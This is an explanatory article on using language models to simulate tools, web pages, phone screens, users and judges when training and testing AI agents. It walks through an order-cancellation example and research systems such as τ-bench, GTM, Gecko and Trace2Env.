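# Language models as simulated tools, websites and users for training and testing AI agents

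## What is being simulated, and why not use the real thing?

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over several steps by calling tools, operating software or exchanging messages with a person. Its next step depends on the response to the last one, so training or testing an agent requires something that responds to its actions. In principle, this can be the real service or a copy of it written in code. Since about 2023, developers have also used a second language model, called a simulator, to write the responses in place of the real tool, website or person.

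Developers now train and test agents with simulators in place of shop databases, search engines, phone screens and impatient customers. A simulator's mistakes can cause an agent to learn bad habits during training, and can keep developers from noticing an agent's bad habits during a test.

### An order to cancel

A simple customer-service request contains all the parts of a simulation. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests customer-service agents in an invented online store with its own rules. In this example, a shopper asks the store to cancel an order for a water bottle and an office chair, which cost $536.65 in total and were paid for by gift card. The agent must first identify the shopper by email address, or by name and zip code. It must then check the order's status, because it may cancel only orders marked "pending". The shopper has to confirm the order number and say either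 that the order is no longer needed or that it was placed by mistake. The status then changes to "cancelled" and the money is refunded to the original payment method, immediately for a gift card and within five to seven business days otherwise.

The agent's call to look up the order is an action, and the text the tool returns is an observation. The rows in the store's database are the state, meaning the facts the environment holds at that moment, whether or not the agent can see them. A trajectory is the full sequence of actions and observations in an attempt. The attempt ends with a reward, a number that measures how well it went, which here is either 1 or 0.

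State and observation come apart more easily than one might expect. Suppose the agent tells the shopper that the refund is on its way but never calls the cancellation tool. The conversation reads perfectly well, and the database still shows a pending order. The opposite trap is also there. In the benchmark's own data the order with these two items has the status "processed", so an agent that checks must refuse to cancel it, and an agent that skips the check has no way of knowing. (From here on, assume that the order is pending.)

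Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models*, describe the loop as a partially observable Markov decision process, the standard mathematical form. The environment is in some state s. The agent takes an action a, and the environment moves to a new state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a). The agent receives an observation o with probability O(o | s, a), and a reward R(s, a). "Partially observable" means that the agent never sees s directly, so it has to choose each action based on its past actions and observations. Training looks for the way of choosing actions that maximizes expected total reward, usually with later rewards counting slightly less.

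### Four parts a model can replace

The most obvious thing to simulate is a tool's response. In an example from *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training* (Li, Inan and colleagues, 2025), an agent asks for a customer's account details, but the simulator has no record of them. The simulator takes what it can from the reservation already under discussion, fills in the rest with plausible data, and returns a profile with a street address, a date of birth and a credit card.

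If the agent works through the store's website instead, the action is a click on a "cancel" button and the observation is the next page. A language model can write that page too, as HTML or as a text outline of its buttons and fields. A model can also act as a user simulator, which writes the shopper's messages by following a private instruction about what the shopper wants and how the shopper behaves. A model that scores whether the agent's attempt succeeded is called a judge.

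Few systems replace all four. Yao and colleagues run their tools as ordinary Python code, use a language model only for the shopper, and judge success by comparing the final database with the one correct outcome. *ZeroSearch* (Sun, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) replaces only the search engine. *Klear-AgentForge* (2025) combines real code interpreters with simulated tools that run on either fixed rules or language models. In *AutoForge* (2025), the environment is code and the user is a model, and training masks out errors caused by the user's hallucinations. *Agent World Model* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses code for the tools and a judge to decide success, but also gives the judge a code-generated comparison of the database before and after.

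Simia-RL, the reinforcement learning system of Li, Inan and colleagues, simulates even the judge. One model, OpenAI's o4-mini, writes the tool responses and then decides whether the agent completed the task. Nobody has to build a store or write a test for success, but nothing outside the model checks its answers. If it wrongly lets the agent cancel an order that has already shipped, it may well score the attempt as a success. A comparison with a stored database would catch the mistake. Saying that an agent was "trained in simulation" is therefore not very informative without saying which parts were simulated, and whether the judge was simulated matters at least as much as whether the tools were.

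### Responses from a model and responses from code

An executable environment produces its responses by running code against stored data. Each call takes the current state and an action and returns a new state and an observation. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), the Qwen team's report on a model trained to simulate environments, defines a language world model as a function that takes a description of the environment, the history so far and the current action, and predicts the next observation. This function does not return an updated state. The description may include a starting state, but everything that has happened since is recorded only as text in the history.

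In the running example, the difference shows up late, when the agent cancels the order at step four and looks it up again at step nine. The executable store reads the status "cancelled" from the order's row. The simulator has to work out the status again from the transcript, and it may well get it right, but this isn't guaranteed.

Whether a language model wrote an environment's code is a separate question from whether it simulates the environment, though the word "synthetic" tends to blur the two. Language models now write whole executable environments, and they play no further part in the simulation once the code exists. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes the language model in such systems as the author of the simulated world. Wang, Xu and colleagues had GPT-5 write 1,000 such environments for roughly $57 per hundred, each with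 a database and, on average, about 35 tools and 2,000 lines of code.

This code is often buggy. Two language models reviewed a sample of 100 of the environments. One found bugs in 74% of them and the other in 83%, and by their counts the bugs blocked 14% and 11.5% of the tasks, respectively. The team also inspected the bugs and attributed 44% of them to unusual inputs that the code did not handle, such as a missing value, and another 14% to operations that broke the database's own constraints. In training, though, only about 4% of attempts hit an environment error.

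If a cancellation tool written in code crashes on orders without a payment record, it will do so every time, for every agent, and a programmer can find the bug and fix it. A language model simulating the same tool may credit the refund to the wrong card in one attempt and the right one in the next, and there is no faulty line of code to fix. Bugs in code also tend to stop the agent, with an error message or a task that nobody can finish, whereas a simulator can return a fluent answer to a call that the real store would have rejected. That kind of error is more worrying because it is harder to notice from the trajectory alone.

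Code can simulate an environment only if someone can state the rules. Li, Wang and colleagues recommend code where the environment's behaviour is fixed and can be expressed as rules, as with a tool interface or a game, and a language model where behaviour depends on broad knowledge of the world. Code suits cancelling an order but not a search engine over the open web, because no one can write down what the engine would return for every query.

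### Imitation and trial

There are two ways to train an agent, and they require different things from the environment. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate existing trajectories, often produced by a stronger model, so no environment has to respond during training. Li, Inan and colleagues even have a model write an entire trajectory at once: the customer's request, the agent's reasoning, the tool calls and the tools' replies. The imagined store has to stay consistent only within that trajectory, and the same model writes both the agent's actions and the environment's responses.

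In reinforcement learning the agent makes its own attempts, and training makes the rewarded behaviour more likely. Much recent work uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), in which the agent tries the same task several times. Each attempt's reward r is converted to a score relative to the group, (r − μ)/σ, where μ is the group's average reward and σ its standard deviation. If the agent tries the cancellation eight times and succeeds three times, the average is 0.375, each success scores about +1.3 and each failure about −0.8. Training then makes the model more likely to repeat what it did in the successes. If all eight attempts earn the same reward, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from them.

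The training method has access only to the reward, not to the facts about the store. It also needs an environment that can respond to whatever the agent tries. An agent in training will ask for the refund twice, invent an order number, or cancel first and check afterwards. A simulator that is reliable when the agent acts as expected can be much less reliable in these cases.

### Reasons to avoid the real service

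The most obvious reason to use a simulation is the number of requests that training requires. In the training runs of Wang, Xu and colleagues, each update to the model used 1,024 separate copies of an environment, with up to 20 turns in each. A full run had up to 96 updates, so it could involve nearly two million exchanges. Sun, Qiao and colleagues note that training a search agent may take hundreds of thousands of queries, and a commercial search engine charges for them. Live services also limit how quickly they accept requests, so even a developer willing to pay may have to wait.

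Actions on a live system also persist. GRPO needs several attempts from the same starting point, but once the first attempt has cancelled a real order, there is no pending order left for the second. Most attempts go wrong early in training, and on a live store mistaken refunds would pay out real money. Access is another obstacle, because many services offer no public interface, their records are private, and an outside developer cannot run a company's internal software. Building a copy by hand is slow. For example, τ²-bench, the successor to Yao and colleagues' benchmark, covers only three domains.

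These are all good reasons to avoid the real service, but most of them also support writing an executable copy. A database resets instantly, charges nothing per query and contains no real customers. The case for using a language model instead has to rest on what code does badly. Code handles open-ended settings badly because nobody can write down their rules. It also has to be written and checked for each new environment, although language models have reduced that work considerably.

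The remaining reason is control, which the Qwen team emphasizes. Some failures are rare in real use but matter a great deal when they happen, such as a refund service timing out after an order has been cancelled. With a simulator, a developer can request such a failure in a sentence. One of the Qwen team's instructions describes a computer with two gigabytes of free disk space, on which a large software package must download completely and then fail while unpacking. A programmer could produce the same failure in code, but would have to program each case separately.

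The Qwen report describes its purpose as "Not for Cost Reduction". It lists settings where real execution is infeasible because operations are irreversible, the software is proprietary or no public version exists, and it also cites the targeted failures as a reason to simulate. Sun, Qiao and colleagues, by contrast, name the price of search queries and the unpredictable quality of the returned documents as their two main motives. Wang, Xu and colleagues count expense as a drawback of simulators, since every step of every attempt may need a call to a large model. These positions are compatible because whether a simulator saves money depends on its size and what it replaces. A model with three billion parameters can cost less than a paid search engine, but the larger Qwen simulator has 397 billion and would be unlikely to save money on terminal commands that an ordinary computer runs for almost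 nothing.

### Before language models

Researchers who built telephone booking systems ran into the same problem in the 1990s. They wanted their systems to learn by trial and error what to ask next, when to confirm an answer and how to recover from a misheard word. *A Survey of Statistical User Simulation Techniques* (Schatzmann, Weilhammer and colleagues, 2006) explains why recorded conversations were not enough. Collections typically held on the order of a thousand annotated dialogues, while one system of the time distinguished on the order of 10^87 possible conversation states. More seriously, a fixed collection contains only strategies that somebody has already tried, which may not include the best one. Testing on real people was slow and needed many subjects, so researchers built artificial callers for the systems to practise on.

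Some early simulated callers followed deterministic rules, which cannot reproduce the variety of real behaviour. Schatzmann and colleagues credit Eckert, Levin and Pieraccini with the first statistical simulated caller, in 1997. It predicted the caller's next move only from the system's last move, so the conversation often made no sense as a whole, even though each reply fit the question before it. In their example, the caller is flying from New York and, one question later, to New York. A simulator that loses track of a cancelled order has the same weakness on a much larger scale.

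The fix was to give the simulated caller a memory and a fixed goal. Schatzmann's design, published in 2007, combines a goal with an "agenda", a stack of things the caller still means to say, in order of priority. *User Simulation for Evaluating Information Access Systems* (2023) points out that the literature often wrongly classifies this design as rule-based, though it is a probabilistic framework.

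The other precursor was the text adventure game, in which a program keeps track of rooms and objects, the player types a command, and the program prints what happens. *EnvSimBench* (2026), a benchmark for simulators, counts such games among the executable environments that researchers already used to test agents. The games' observations were already prose, so a language model could replace the program without any change to the agent.

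The use of language models as simulators began in earnest in 2023. Two planning systems from that year, RAP and LLM-MCTS, are among the earliest examples in the survey by Li, Wang and colleagues. In both, a language model predicts the result of a move before the agent makes it. In June, *ToolAlpaca* (2023) trained small models on about 3,000 simulated cases of tool use. Later that year, ToolEmu used a language model to emulate tools to expose unsafe behaviour. The number of such systems has grown quickly since 2025, and some reuse parts of older simulators. For example, the user simulator in *ARGUS* (2026) is a language model that must update a written agenda stack, item by item, before it writes the user's reply.

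## How does a language model stand in for a tool?

In the shop example, the agent has looked up the order, seen that it is pending and asked the shopper for a reason. It then calls the cancellation tool with the order number and the reason "no longer needed". An executable environment would run the function with that name, but in a simulated one, the program that connects the two models sends the call to the simulator in a prompt and returns the simulator's text to the agent as the tool's response.

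### One call, step by step

A simulator needs at least the tool's documentation, which describes what the tool does and includes an argument schema, a list of the arguments, their types and the values they may take. Yue, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ParaAgent*, trained an agent with a simulator that receives little else. They instruct the model to act as a backend server and return a single object in JSON, a text format that programs can read, with one field for errors and one for the response. They then supply the documentation and the arguments. The prompt does not include earlier calls or a shop's policy.

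The documentation is enough to simulate a tool that looks up words in a dictionary, but not one that cancels an order, because it doesn't include what the order contained, how the shopper paid or whether the parcel has left the warehouse. The simulator will still write a reply without these facts. A fuller prompt includes the policy, so that the simulator can refuse a call that breaks it, and the history, so that it can copy facts instead of inventing them. Some prompts also include a few replies from the real tool as examples of the format.

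Suppose that the history is in the prompt, and that the earlier lookup returned a total of $536.65 and a gift card as the payment method. The simulator could then write:

```
{"status": "cancelled", "refund": 536.65, "refund_to": "gift card", "arrives": "immediately"}
```

It could also write:

```
{"status": "cancelled", "refund": 536.65, "refund_to": "credit card", "arrives": "5-7 business days"}
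```

The second reply is wrong only because the lookup a few turns earlier showed a gift card. Its fields and amount are right, and the shop does take five to seven business days to refund a card. A program that checks the format would accept the reply, and the agent would probably tell the shopper to wait a week.

The connecting program puts the reply in the agent's history where a real tool's output would go, without marking it as simulated. If the simulator also reads the history, its next prompt will include the reply. The history now contains both a gift card and a credit card, and later replies may be based on either.

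A simulator has to invent some of its outputs, and this does little harm when the tool is imaginary. In *Mock Worlds, Real Skills*, Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained agents on tasks and tools that a language model had made up, and they print one run in full. The agent has to put together a newsletter for an elderly resident, and it calls a transcription tool with a link to a voice recording that doesn't exist. The simulator returns a transcript about planting marigolds every spring, with a confidence score of 0.96. When the agent calls another tool for a quotation about gardens and memory, it gets a real line of Wordsworth, attributed to the correct poem. The model had learned the poem but made up the transcript, and the agent has no reason to trust one more than the other.

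The invented transcript only has to fit the rest of the task, because there is no true transcript for it to contradict. The standard is stricter for a simulator of an existing shop, whose replies should agree with the shop's records as well as with each other.

### Why the same call gets different answers

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, and the program that runs it usually draws one at random, weighted by those probabilities. If the prompt determines the answer, nearly every draw gives the same one. If the agent asks for a delivery date that isn't in the prompt, the simulator may reply "Tuesday" in one attempt and "Friday" in the next. The conversation before the call also differs a little between attempts, which changes the probabilities.

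Lyu and colleagues argue that this undermines reinforcement learning. In the earlier example of eight attempts with three successes, suppose the agent makes the same lookup every time, but the simulator returns "pending" in three attempts and "delivered" in five. If the judge rewards only a completed cancellation, the same lookup gets a score of about +1.3 when the order is pending and −0.8 when it is delivered. Worse, an agent that rightly refuses to cancel a delivered order gets the same penalty as one that forgot to ask for a reason.

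This is a problem of noise more than bias. Real environments can be random too, and the effects of chance average out over enough attempts. But Lyu and colleagues use groups of only 16 attempts, and GRPO compares the attempts in a group as if the task were the same in each.

Lyu and colleagues make the simulator's replies consistent by keeping a list, for each task, of earlier tool calls and the replies to them. When a new call arrives, the simulator looks for a listed call that means the same thing and repeats its reply. If it finds none, it writes a new reply, and the program adds the pair to the list. The whole list is in the simulator's prompt, so the model does both the matching and the writing in one pass. This works because each task has its own small set of tools, about four on average. It would not work for a large shared set. With 16 attempts of ten calls each, a list could reach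 at most 160 entries, but the average was about 30.

The list records each call's tool, arguments and reply, but not the state at the time. In the shop example, if the agent looks up an order, cancels it and looks it up again, the two lookups are identical calls, so the rule of repeating the earlier reply would wrongly return "pending". The same problem could arise in one of the tasks that Lyu and colleagues describe, where the agent verifies the state of a database, rolls it back, and might well want to verify it again. It doesn't arise in the newsletter task, because nothing the agent does there changes what a later call should return.

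After training, an eight-billion-parameter model improved on τ²-bench, whose tools run as code, from 15.0% to 34.5% on airline tasks, from 8.8% to 38.2% on telecom tasks and from 32.5% to 57.2% on retail tasks. It is less clear whether the simulated tools caused these gains. The training data also included about 4,000 mathematics and search problems, and training on those alone raised the airline, telecom and retail scores to 22.0%, 26.1% and 38.2%. Adding simulated tasks whose instructions gave every detail, so that the agent never had to question the user, left the scores about the same, at 22.0%, 28.9% and 35.3%. The large gain came only when a simulated user held back information that the agent needed.

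Lyu and colleagues say the list made training much more stable, but they never trained an agent without it, so its contribution is unknown. They did try increasing the simulator's size from 30 billion to 235 billion parameters, which made no difference to the agent. This is perhaps unsurprising for imaginary tools, since there is no real tool for a larger model to imitate more accurately.

### Checks in front of the model

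Storing replies is an older idea. StableToolBench, which Guo and colleagues released in 2024, tested agents on thousands of public APIs, the interfaces through which one program calls another. Many of the services behind these APIs had changed or gone offline, which changed the scores, so StableToolBench answered calls from a cache of recorded responses and used a language model when the cache had no match. Its 2025 successor, MirrorAPI, fine-tuned a model to answer calls, using requests and responses from more than 7,000 real APIs.

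Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Gecko*, fault StableToolBench for having no check on arguments, so that it answers even invalid calls, and for treating each call in isolation from the conversation before it. (They built a competing simulator, so they have an interest in the comparison, but both points are about how the system is designed rather than how well it scores.)

In ToolEnv, the simulator of Yue and colleagues, ordinary code first checks that the tool exists and that the call includes the required arguments in the form the schema specifies. This code also injects failures, such as rate limits and network errors, so that the agent learns to cope with them. The failure rate was 5% when the team generated demonstrations for the agent to imitate. If a valid call matches an entry in a cache of earlier responses, the agent receives the stored response. Otherwise a fine-tuned model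 with 14 billion parameters writes a new one, which is added to the cache. The cache saves money and makes repeated calls consistent. But if it matches on the call alone, it will return an outdated response when an order has changed since the earlier call, as the list of Lyu and colleagues does.

Code can check an argument's type but not its meaning. Gecko, in which an agent rehearses a task before using the real tools, therefore adds a second check. A helper model reads the tool's description and checks whether the argument fits it. For example, if a stock-price tool expects a ticker symbol such as AAPL and the agent sends "Apple Inc.", the call passes the first check because the schema requires only text, so the helper model has to catch the mistake. On a set of simple one-call tasks, the two checks together accepted every correct call and caught every error of form. They caught 63% to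 71% of the errors of meaning, depending on the helper model.

For the cancellation tool, the code would reject any reason not on the shop's list. A correctly formatted order number that belongs to nobody could pass both checks, because only the shop's database can rule it out.

### What the simulator learns from

A general-purpose model can simulate a tool without special training. Researchers fine-tune models to make their replies more like those of real tools, and how well this works depends on where the example replies come from.

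Yue and colleagues collected 50,011 tool interfaces in 52 categories, with sports, data, finance and social media among the largest. They started with 747,226 pairs of requests and responses and kept 241,949 after cleaning. The paper calls these real-world pairs, which is mostly accurate, but 10,000 of them come from the Simia data of Li, Inan and colleagues, in which a language model wrote the tools' responses. Language models also helped to clean and complete the rest. The paper's counts for each source add up to just under 12,000 distinct interfaces with at least one example, so the simulator has only documentation for about three quarters of the tools.

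Reinforcement learning in ToolEnv raised a four-billion-parameter agent's success rate on ToolBench from 31.9%, after imitation alone, to 49.7%, so the simulator was good enough for the agent to learn something from it. But Yue and colleagues do not report how accurate the simulator's responses are, and they did not train the same agent in another environment for comparison. The test may also not be fully independent of simulation, since they cite StableToolBench as the source of their version of ToolBench.

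Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *GTM*, instead built their general simulator without any real responses. GTM (Generalist Tool Model) has only 1.5 billion parameters. Its training data cover more than 20,000 tools in some 300 domains. A language model generated many of the tools, starting from fields such as finance and healthcare, and the team took the rest from two existing collections. A language model then wrote sample calls and responses for each tool, and further checks removed pairs that had formatting errors, were inconsistent or did not fit the tool's description. Some samples are multi-turn conversations in which the last call depends on earlier turns. Others pair a deliberately faulty call, which has a missing argument or an impossible value, with a helpful error message.

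To measure accuracy, the team had a model with 72 billion parameters judge GTM's responses. The judge passed 95.5% of responses to single calls on every criterion, 86.7% of those in conversations and 86.1% of those to faulty calls, for an average of 89.4%. The same small model scored 61.2% before training, and an untuned model with 14 billion parameters scored 85.8%. The gain is large for such a small model, but the criteria covered only format, logic, completeness, fit with the request and, in conversations, continuity. The team did not compare the responses with what a real tool would have returned. A refund to the wrong card could pass if the judge missed the earlier lookup, and a made-up street address would pass even if the judge made no mistakes.

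Ren and colleagues then trained agents with GTM in place of three real tools. When GTM simulated a web search tool, which resembles tools in its training data, the agent's score rose from 0.328 to 0.417, compared with 0.424 for an agent trained on the real search service. Training took 5,255 seconds with GTM and 33,092 with the real service. Before testing a document retrieval tool, the team removed everything similar from GTM's training data. The agent's score rose from 0.21 to 0.34 by step 40 and then collapsed, while the agent trained with the real tool reached about 0.40. An agent that used GTM for the first 30 steps and the real tool for the other 70 scored 0.41.

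Both results need qualifying because GTM received the correct answer to each question during training and wrote its search results around it. This is a sensible way to train an agent when the answers are already known, but the experiments don't show that a small model can replace a search engine. The collapse on the retrieval tool is also more striking because it happened even though GTM had the answers.

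The third tool compiles and times programs for graphics processors. Ren and colleagues fine-tuned GTM on the real tool's results, after which it correctly predicted whether a program would compile in 91% of cases. Its estimates of running time had a median error of 0.1 milliseconds but a mean error of 7 milliseconds, so a few must have been far off. Before training, none of the agent's programs ran at least as fast as the standard version. After 40 training steps with GTM, 5% did, compared with 8% for an agent trained with the real compiler. Training with GTM was 11 times faster. Whether the time saved justifies the weaker result depends on how long the final agent will be in use.

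### Keeping track of what has changed

A simulator of this kind has no stored record of which orders the agent has cancelled, no matter how good its training data is. One remedy is to write down the state after every call.

In Gecko, a model updates a short plain-text summary of the task so far after each simulated response. For example, if the cart held three apples and the agent removed one, the updated summary lists two. The next response has to agree with the summary. When the agent finishes, a judge compares the summary and the agent's tool calls with a checklist for the task. If something is missing, the agent tries again from the same starting point. When the agent uses the real tools, its prompt includes a plan that passed as guidance.

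This raised GPT-4o's success on a set of multi-turn tasks from 61.0% to 72.0%. Success was 68.0% without the state summary and 61.5% without the judge, so the simulated responses helped the agent little unless a judge commented on its attempt. Zhang and colleagues also tried putting all of Gecko's jobs into a single prompt, but success was then 58.0%, lower than with no rehearsal.

The judge's accuracy gives an indirect measure of how good the simulated responses are. The judge identified 96.7% of correct solutions when the tool responses were real and 91.3% when they were simulated. In both cases it identified 87.5% of failed solutions and counted the other one in eight as a success.

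A summary can record only what has come up so far, so it can't supply reservations or stock levels from a database the simulator can't access. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that Gecko does badly in these cases. On τ²-bench, they send calls that only read data, such as a customer lookup, to the benchmark's real database, and use Gecko to simulate the calls that change something. In the shop example, the agent would see the true order and then make a simulated cancellation that never reaches the shop. This prevents most of the made-up data, but it requires access to the live data.

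### Building a simulator from recordings

A company may be unable to share its internal software but still have logs of people or agents using it. Long, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Traces to Agentic Worlds*, built a simulator for this situation called Trace2Env, which involves no model training. A language model first turns the logs into a reference work, the "worldbook", and a second model then consults it while simulating the software.

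To build the worldbook, a model first goes through each recorded action and response and extracts what happened and which facts about the environment changed. It uses these notes to define a common vocabulary of actions and state fields. It then proposes rules with conditions and effects, and a further pass tries to refute every rule against the recorded steps. Pairs of recordings in which the same action once worked and once failed are especially useful, because the difference may point to a condition that the rule left out. For example, one successful cancellation and one refusal in a shop's logs might be enough to suggest that an order must be pending to be cancelled. Only rules that survive this check become executable. The worldbook also keeps the original responses word for word and links each rule to the steps that support it.

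The worldbook for ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, was built from 40 successful recordings with 836 steps in total. It contains 15 types of action, 10 state fields and 17 of 23 candidate executable rules. The recorded responses may be more valuable than the rules and notes. In an ablation on terminal commands, adding recorded responses to a bare vocabulary raised the quality of simulated responses by about 2.5 points out of 100. Adding rules and notes without the recorded responses lowered it by about one point, which is close to the margin of error.

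The worldbook never changes during a simulation. A separate episode state holds the facts of the current run, and a memory holds the run's actions and responses in order. This separation is meant to keep facts from leaking between runs. For example, a recorded cancellation can show how the shop words its confirmation, but the credit card in it belongs to another customer. Trace2Env therefore labels each retrieved item as supporting evidence, uncertain, or usable only for its format. The simulator must treat any fact missing from the episode state as unknown, so it should not report that a file doesn't exist merely because nobody has mentioned it.

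When the agent acts, the simulating model can look things up in the worldbook, the state and the memory, making up to eight requests per action. It then submits proposed changes to the state, along with the text that the agent will see. Ordinary code tries the changes on a copy of the state and checks that each one refers to a declared field that is allowed to change, that the new value has the right type, and that no constraint is broken. If every check passes, the code commits the changes and returns the text.

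The design's weak point is how it handles rejected changes. By default, the code discards them but keeps the text, so the agent could read that its order is cancelled while the episode state still lists it as pending. The separate state was supposed to prevent this kind of contradiction. A stricter setting records a failure instead, but Long and colleagues ran their experiments with the default.

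In the first of two tests, the simulator predicted one response at a time from a real history, and GPT-5.2 graded the result. The average score over seven environments rose from 69.5 with a plain prompt to 75.9 with Trace2Env. For terminal commands, switching off state tracking lowered the score by only about one point. This is weaker evidence against state tracking than it seems, because each prediction started from a true history, so errors could not build up.

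The second test lets the simulator's errors build up. An agent attempts each task once in the real game and once in the simulated one. The team then replays the simulated attempt's actions in the real game. If the simulator behaved like the game, the actions should still work. The consistency ratio is the success rate on replay divided by the agent's ordinary success rate in the real game, so a ratio of 1 means the two rates are equal. The test used 100 tasks in ALFWorld and 40 in SciWorld, a text game about science experiments.

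| Game | Simulator | Success in real game | Success in simulator | Success on replay | Consistency ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | Plain prompt | 93% | 97% | 3% | 0.03 |
| ALFWorld | Trace2Env | 93% | 88% | 85% | 0.91 |
| SciWorld | Plain prompt | 85% | 92.5% | 45% | 0.53 |
| SciWorld | Trace2Env | 85% | 87.5% | 60% | 0.71 |

In both games the agent did best in the less faithful simulator. When the simulator was given a plain prompt, the agent completed 97% of the ALFWorld tasks, but almost none of those successes worked in the real game. In one run, for example, the agent had to put two tissue boxes on a coffee table and typed a command beginning with "put", which the real game does not support. The plainly prompted simulator replied that the box was now on the table. Its later replies were consistent with this, so the agent fetched the other box, "put" it on the table as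 well and finished the task. On replay, the real game responded to each of these commands with "Nothing happens." Trace2Env gave that response to the first "put" command. The agent then checked what it was carrying, asked for help, found that the right verb was "move" and completed the task in a way that also worked in the real game.

A single wrong verb may explain much of the 3%, since so many household tasks end with putting something somewhere. If so, nearly every run failed because the plain prompt accepted one command it should have rejected, not because it simulated the house badly overall. The comparison is also slightly uneven, because Trace2Env had 836 recorded steps of the game to consult and the plain prompt had none. Long and colleagues tested a simpler simulator that pastes similar recorded steps into the prompt, and it achieved a good part of the gain in single predictions.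 But they left it out of the replay test, so it is unclear how much of the 85% is due to the separate state and how much to having recorded steps to consult.

Recordings also cover only what somebody has tried. The ALFWorld worldbook came entirely from successful attempts, which contained some mistakes but presumably few of the strange actions an untrained agent produces. Long and colleagues did not train an agent in Trace2Env, and the price would make that difficult. One simulated terminal response took five model calls, 38 seconds and about 19 cents, compared with roughly 4 cents for a plain prompt. At that rate, a full training run like that of Wang, Xu and colleagues, with nearly two million exchanges, would cost about $370,000. Leaving out the step-by-step consultation cuts the price to about 5 cents per response and keeps around 80% of the improvement in single predictions.

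## How does a language model stand in for a website, a search engine or a screen?

A tool often responds with a single line of JSON, but a web page can run to thousands of tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes). Most of the page is unrelated to the agent's last action. If the agent in the shop example uses the website, the simulator has to write the whole order page, including menus and links, and write it again after every click.

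### From page to text

A browser receives a page as HTML, the code that describes its content and structure. A language model can read and write HTML directly, but much of it consists of scripts and layout instructions that don't help an agent find a button. The usual alternative is the accessibility tree, a nested outline of the page that browsers produce for screen readers. Each entry gives an element's role (such as button or text box), its name and properties such as whether the user must fill it in. *WebWorld* (Xiao, Tu and colleagues, 2026) uses a version in which each element also has an identifier, which the agent quotes to specify which element to click. Android has a similar structure, the view hierarchy, which lists the nested elements on a phone's screen.

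The page for the shopper's order might look like this:

```
[12] heading "Order details"
[15] text "Status: pending"
[18] text "Total: $536.65"
[21] button "Cancel order"
[24] link "My orders"
```

A simulator can also draw the screen as an image. Xiao and colleagues decided against this partly because image generators tended to blur small text. That objection soon became weaker. Later the same year, *GUI-CC* (Fu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared simulators that predict the next phone screen from only the current screen and the action. GPT Image 2, which draws the next screen, scored 55.0 out of 100 overall, and Claude Opus 4.7, which wrote it as HTML, scored 52.0. However, most of the other image models did much worse, and agents that read text still need a text version of the page.

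### What the next page has to get right

Suppose the agent clicks element 21. The shop asks for a reason before it cancels anything, so the next page should contain a form:

```
[12] heading "Order details"
[15] text "Status: pending"
[31] dropdown "Reason for cancelling" (required)
[34] button "Confirm"
```

Writing this page requires knowledge of how shops work, in particular that the first click doesn't yet cancel the order. Once the agent has chosen a reason and confirmed, the status should change to "cancelled" and the total should stay at $536.65. If the agent then follows the link to "My orders", the simulator has to list this order as cancelled, next to other orders that it generates. Those orders have to stay the same from then on too.

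A typical click leaves most of a page unchanged, so some simulators predict only what changes. Li, Wang and colleagues report that this works well for comparing possible next actions, because the output is short and training concentrates on the effect of the click. But short descriptions of changes lose their value fastest when an agent plans many steps ahead. An agent that acts inside the simulation also needs a complete page to act on. DynaWeb therefore describes the predicted change in words, then applies it to the old accessibility tree to produce the new one.

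Fu and colleagues call a run consistent if some plausible sequence of hidden states could have produced all its screens. In one of their tests, a simulator starts from a real phone screen and receives the actions from a recorded task one at a time. It produces each new screen from its own earlier ones, so its mistakes carry over. Claude Opus 4.7, the best simulator overall, scored 99.6 for producing usable screens but only 16.4 for task progress, which reflects whether the recorded actions remain possible. No simulator scored above 16.7 for progress. Some runs ended up in the wrong app or lost a saved change, and others returned to a home screen that was missing the app the task needed.

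Giving Claude the earlier screens and actions raised its two consistency scores from 46.9 to 65.0 and from 78.1 to 93.8, but its progress score rose only from 13.1 to 16.4. The progress gain may be small partly because the test is strict. A simulated shop that puts its cancel button in a different menu could be coherent and still have nothing on screen that matches the next recorded tap.

### Learning from a million trajectories

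Xiao and colleagues trained simulators with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters on about 1.06 million items, which they describe as trajectories from the open web. Their own breakdown is less impressive:

| Source | Items |
|---|---|
| Programs clicking at random on public websites, for 3 to 10 steps | 293,511 |
| Agents exploring websites with goals of their own, for up to 30 steps | 38,356 |
| Agents carrying out assigned tasks, successful attempts only | 94,001 |
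| Existing public collections of agent trajectories | 37,568 |
| Trajectories converted into HTML, XML and other formats | 47,855 |
| General chat, question answering and verbal descriptions of page changes | 547,758 |

Just over half of the items are the chat in the last row, which the team included mainly so that the model wouldn't lose its general abilities. In the paper's introduction, the team lists the first three sources as 43.3%, 20.4% and 16.1% of the data, but these are shares of file size. By number of items, they are about 28%, 4% and 9%. The collection is still far larger than earlier ones for web simulators, which mostly had 4,000 to 70,000 trajectories.

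The random clicks add variety because the programs took web addresses from the collections used to train language models. The exploring agents add longer sequences, in which later pages depend on earlier choices. One of their prompts includes an instruction to create data "where a memoryless model is guaranteed to fail," with examples such as choosing a size and a colour before adding a shirt to the cart.

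Training has two stages. In the first, the model learns to predict the next page from the earlier pages and actions, which took four days on 16 graphics processors for the smallest model. The second stage takes about two hours and uses only 1,000 examples, each with an explanation of what the action should do, followed by the next page. After both stages, the smallest model scored 0.561 on the team's combined measure of accuracy and realism. A model that skipped the first stage and trained on 10,000 such examples scored 0.510, so the simulator seems to learn mostly from seeing many pages.

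To make training data for agents, Xiao and colleagues start with a specific task, such as booking a flight to London on March 15th, and have a model rewrite it as a vague one, such as booking a flight somewhere at some time. An agent pursues the vague task on simulated pages. A model then writes a specific task that fits what happened, and the agent attempts it. This avoids asking for a flight that the simulated airline doesn't offer. The team kept 8,000 successful attempts and trained agents to imitate them.

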